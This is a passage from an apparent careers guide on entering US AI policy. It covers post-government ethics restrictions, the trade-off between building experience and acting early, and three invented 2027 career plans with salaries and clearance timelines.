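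The same guide uses a simple model to estimate, very roughly, that the average federal employee in Washington spends 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the career civil service. That average is about two and a half years out of 40, but most people never reach that level and a few stay there for a decade or more. 80,000 Hours expects its readers to do better than average, which may be true, though a careers organisation would hope so anyway.

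### The rules on leaving government

Three of the five now work for, advise or invest in technology companies. Federal law allows this but limits what former officials can do for a new employer. The rules are much stricter for senior staff.

| Who is leaving | Main limit on contacting former colleagues for a new employer |
|---|---|
| Any executive branch civilian or military officer | Permanent ban on the specific contracts, licences or cases they worked on |
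| Senior executive branch officials, including generals | Also a one-year ban on trying to influence their former agency |
| Cabinet secretaries and the president's top aides | Also a two-year ban that covers senior officials in every agency |
| House staff paid $130,500 or more | One-year ban on lobbying their former office or committee |
| Senate staff paid $130,500 or more | One-year ban on lobbying anyone in the Senate |
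| Lower-paid Senate staff who become lobbyists | One-year ban on lobbying their former office or committee |

The ban applies only to House staff paid at least $130,500, which is 75% of a member's salary. That includes most chiefs of staff and many committee staff but very few legislative assistants. General Schedule employees don't earn enough to count as senior officials under the executive branch rules.

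Suppose a GS-13 licensing officer at the Commerce Department reviews an application from Nvidia to sell chips to Malaysia, then joins the company. The officer can never argue with the government about that licence on Nvidia's behalf. But they can call their old colleagues in the first week about a new rule on chip exports, even if they helped to draft it, because the permanent ban covers specific cases and not general rules. An assistant secretary who made the same move would have to wait a year before calling Commerce about the rule, and would face the same permanent ban on licences they had personally worked on. Both could immediately advise Nvidia's lobbyists behind the scenes, as long as they revealed no confidential information.

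Former senior officials can generally contact their old agency on behalf of a university that employs them. An official who joined CSET, which is part of Georgetown, could therefore brief former colleagues sooner than one who joined CNAS.

Other rules apply while people are still in their posts. An executive branch employee who seeks work at a company, even just by sending a CV, must stop handling matters that affect it. Senior officials must also notify their ethics office within three working days of starting negotiations. Congressional staff above the $130,500 threshold must notify their chamber's ethics committee. Pentagon staff who choose contractors face further limits, including a one-year ban in some cases on taking pay from a company that won a contract worth more than $10 million.

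This can be awkward for junior technical staff. Someone who tests models at the Commerce Department's centre and applies to three leading AI companies may have to give up most of their work before they have an offer, and explain why to their manager. It is easier to look for jobs at one or two places at a time, or to wait until a project ends.

Presidents can add their own rules. Biden's appointees had to sign a pledge that extended the one-year ban to two years, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A new president might introduce a similar pledge in January 2029. Breaking the main rules is a crime, so anyone planning to leave should ask an ethics official for written advice before accepting an offer.

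### Build up first or act now?

Some people think newcomers should spend several years building general career capital before they try to influence AI policy, while others think AI is moving too fast for a ten-year plan. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* recommends general experience but warns against degrees that take too long.

Early preparation gets people ready for policy windows and also gives them time to learn from experience. Buchanan's case suggests that newcomers can't learn the most important skills from books. He arrived with a sound argument but still needed years to learn how the government makes decisions. General experience is also safer, because a person who can run a meeting of ten agencies will be useful whatever AI policy looks like in 2032. Neuberger, for example, had spent most of her career on subjects other than AI policy.

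But all this assumes that important decisions will still be open in the 2030s and that people will still be making them much as they do now. It also assumes that someone who spends six years on agriculture or tax will switch to AI afterwards. By then, many people will have a mortgage or will have come to like their field, and either could make them less willing to switch.

One reason to act now is that AI is advancing quickly, and in late 2025 Buchanan saw no sign of a slowdown. Early decisions can also be hard to reverse, and 80,000 Hours suggests the most valuable contribution may be to spot a bad one before it becomes obvious. The field is new and has few experts, so a newcomer can rise quickly. Ball, for example, reached the White House less than two years after his first public essay on AI.

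Acting now makes sense only for people who already have something to offer. Ball could write well and had worked in think tanks. A 22-year-old who publishes confident advice on chip controls without understanding them may mislead someone or damage their own reputation. A person who takes a pay cut to write a newsletter also takes a financial risk, because they may never get a call like the one Ball got from Kratsios.

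Both sides can cite the chip controls as support. Buchanan is proud that his group acted while few people in Washington cared about AI, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But its members could act early because some of them had been studying the subject for years.

Whether a degree is worthwhile depends on when the important decisions will be made. Suppose they will be spread evenly over the next *T* years, and a degree takes *D* of them. The degree is worthwhile only if it makes a person at least *T* / (*T* − *D*) times as effective in each remaining year.

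| When the important decisions end | Two-year master's must multiply effectiveness by | Six-year doctorate must multiply it by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years from now | 1.67 | Too late |
| 10 years from now | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 20 years from now | 1.11 | 1.43 |

The calculation is crude, because students can publish and do internships, decisions tend to come in bursts, and some jobs, such as managing a programme at IARPA, usually require a doctorate. Still, a master's degree can be worthwhile on fairly short timelines, but a doctorate started in 2027 is hard to justify for someone who expects the main decisions by the mid-2030s, unless the research itself would be useful.

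For most people the best compromise is a job close to real decisions, even if it is junior and only partly about AI. It lets them build career capital and move quickly if an opportunity comes up. Buchanan advises students to "get closer to the tech". This is good advice for politics graduates, but engineers probably need more exposure to government.

### Three plans from 2027

The three people in these plans are invented. All are US citizens, and the plans start from conditions in December 2026. Salaries are at 2026 rates. The congressional salaries are medians, so a new hire might earn less.

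| Year | Politics graduate, 22 | Machine learning engineer, 30 | Army captain, 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Staff assistant in the House from June: $61,643 | Stays in industry and applies to RAND and Horizon | Leaves the Army in June for a GS-12 job at the Pentagon: $102,415 |
| 2028 | Legislative correspondent from June: $62,921 | Horizon fellow from July: $130,000 | GS-13 from June: $121,785 |
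| 2029 | Legislative assistant from June: $80,110 | GS-14 job from July: $143,913 | Stays, or becomes a fellow at CNAS: $100,000–185,000 |

**The politics graduate** finishes college in May 2027 with almost no savings. The new Democratic majority will have filled many of its jobs by then, but staff assistants often leave within a year, so jobs will keep opening. The graduate should start applying in early spring and look for a member of Congress who is active on AI. If no job comes up, a summer internship is a reasonable way to start.

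Over three years the graduate would earn about $205,000 before tax. The first time to consider leaving is June 2028. If they have only answered phones and given tours by then, they should look for another office. By June 2029 they would have the two years' experience that CSET has asked of research analysts, but they would also need to know a statistical tool such as Python or R. The analyst job, at $72,000 to $80,000 a year, pays about the same as the legislative assistant job and leaves more time for AI. Someone who prefers Congress could stay and aim for a committee job around 2031.

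The elections of November 2028 are the main risk. If the member loses, the job ends on 3 January 2029, after 19 months, and the graduate falls five months short of CSET's requirement. If the member wins but the party loses the House, the job is safe, though committee posts become scarcer. A Democratic president would open up junior political appointments, and volunteering on the campaign that autumn would help anyone who wants one. A slow security clearance hardly matters, because most jobs in personal offices don't require clearance.

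**The machine learning engineer** has a bachelor's degree and five years' experience, and earns $250,000 a year at an AI company. They missed the 2026 fellowship deadlines. If Horizon keeps to its calendar, they would apply in August 2027 and start in July 2028. They should keep their job until a host has accepted them, and write two or three policy memos while they wait.

RAND is the quicker option. The engineer already has enough experience for its AI policy residency, which pays at least $110,900. An engineer who thinks the next two years are critical should apply there first, as soon as a vacancy opens, and treat Horizon as the fallback.

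The planned year at Horizon and a first year at GS-14 would together pay about $274,000, compared with $500,000 in industry. The engineer should decide in advance how long they can afford the lower pay. July 2029 is the natural time to leave if they still find the work frustrating, and they could then return to industry having given up one year at the higher salary.

Shares can cause more trouble than salary. Officials generally can't work on matters that affect a company they own part of, with an exception for small holdings in listed companies. An engineer with shares in a private AI company may have to sell them, which isn't always possible, or avoid work that affects the company they know best. They should ask the host's ethics office about this before resigning.

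A new president would take office on 20 January 2029, halfway through the fellowship. The host's priorities and hiring plans could change abruptly, as they did at many agencies in January 2025. The engineer can reduce this risk by choosing a host whose work is required by law, or by picking Horizon's Congress track. They should also ask early whether Horizon would renew the fellowship for a second year.

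A clearance delay could ruin this plan. If vetting for a Top Secret clearance began on 1 May 2028 and took the average 205 days, it would finish in late November. If it took a year longer, the fellowship would end before the vetting did. The engineer should choose an office where uncleared staff do real work, and ask the supervisor what the last uncleared fellow did.

**The Army captain** was commissioned in May 2020 after an ROTC scholarship and has a Secret clearance. To leave in June 2027, the captain would need to ask the Army for release about now, since it normally asks for at least six months' notice. The captain earns about $93,000 in basic pay and at least $24,000 in allowances, so a GS-12 job at $102,415 would be a pay cut.

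If hiring takes the official average of 101 days, a manager would have to confirm the need for the job by 20 February for the captain to start on 1 June. The captain should start applying now, mainly for jobs on autonomous weapons or military purchases of AI, where veterans' preference helps. Military retirees normally have to wait 180 days before taking a civilian job at the Pentagon, but the captain is leaving without retiring, so the rule doesn't apply.

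If there is no offer by May, the captain could work for a member of one of the Armed Services Committees, where a legislative assistant earns about $80,000 and military experience is valuable. A master's degree is the other fallback. The Post-9/11 GI Bill, which pays veterans' tuition and some living costs, doesn't count the four years that repaid the scholarship, but the captain has served three more and qualifies for the full benefit. Applications for autumn 2027 are often due in December or January, so it makes sense to apply to one or two universities before knowing whether an offer will come.

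The captain still owes one year in the reserves. Staying on part-time after that would pay about $16,000 a year and keep them in touch with how units use AI. By June 2029 they would have two years in policy and seven in the military, and could apply to CNAS, much as Scharre moved there from the Pentagon. They could also apply to a House committee, where median pay for professional staff is $129,509.

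A change of president might even help the captain, because new appointees will probably want to revisit the rules on autonomous weapons, and an analyst with 19 months' experience could explain how the current ones work. Having no party record would be an advantage with either side. But if the post is one where agencies can dismiss staff at will, the new team could remove the captain without the usual appeal.

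The effect of a slow clearance depends on the job. The captain's existing Secret clearance should transfer in days. If the post also needs Top Secret, vetting that starts on 1 June would finish in late December 2027 on average, or late December 2028 with a year's delay. With that delay, the captain could not attend the more sensitive meetings for most of the plan's first two years. Going to a think tank or university first carries a different risk, because an unused clearance is usually easy to restore for only about two years.
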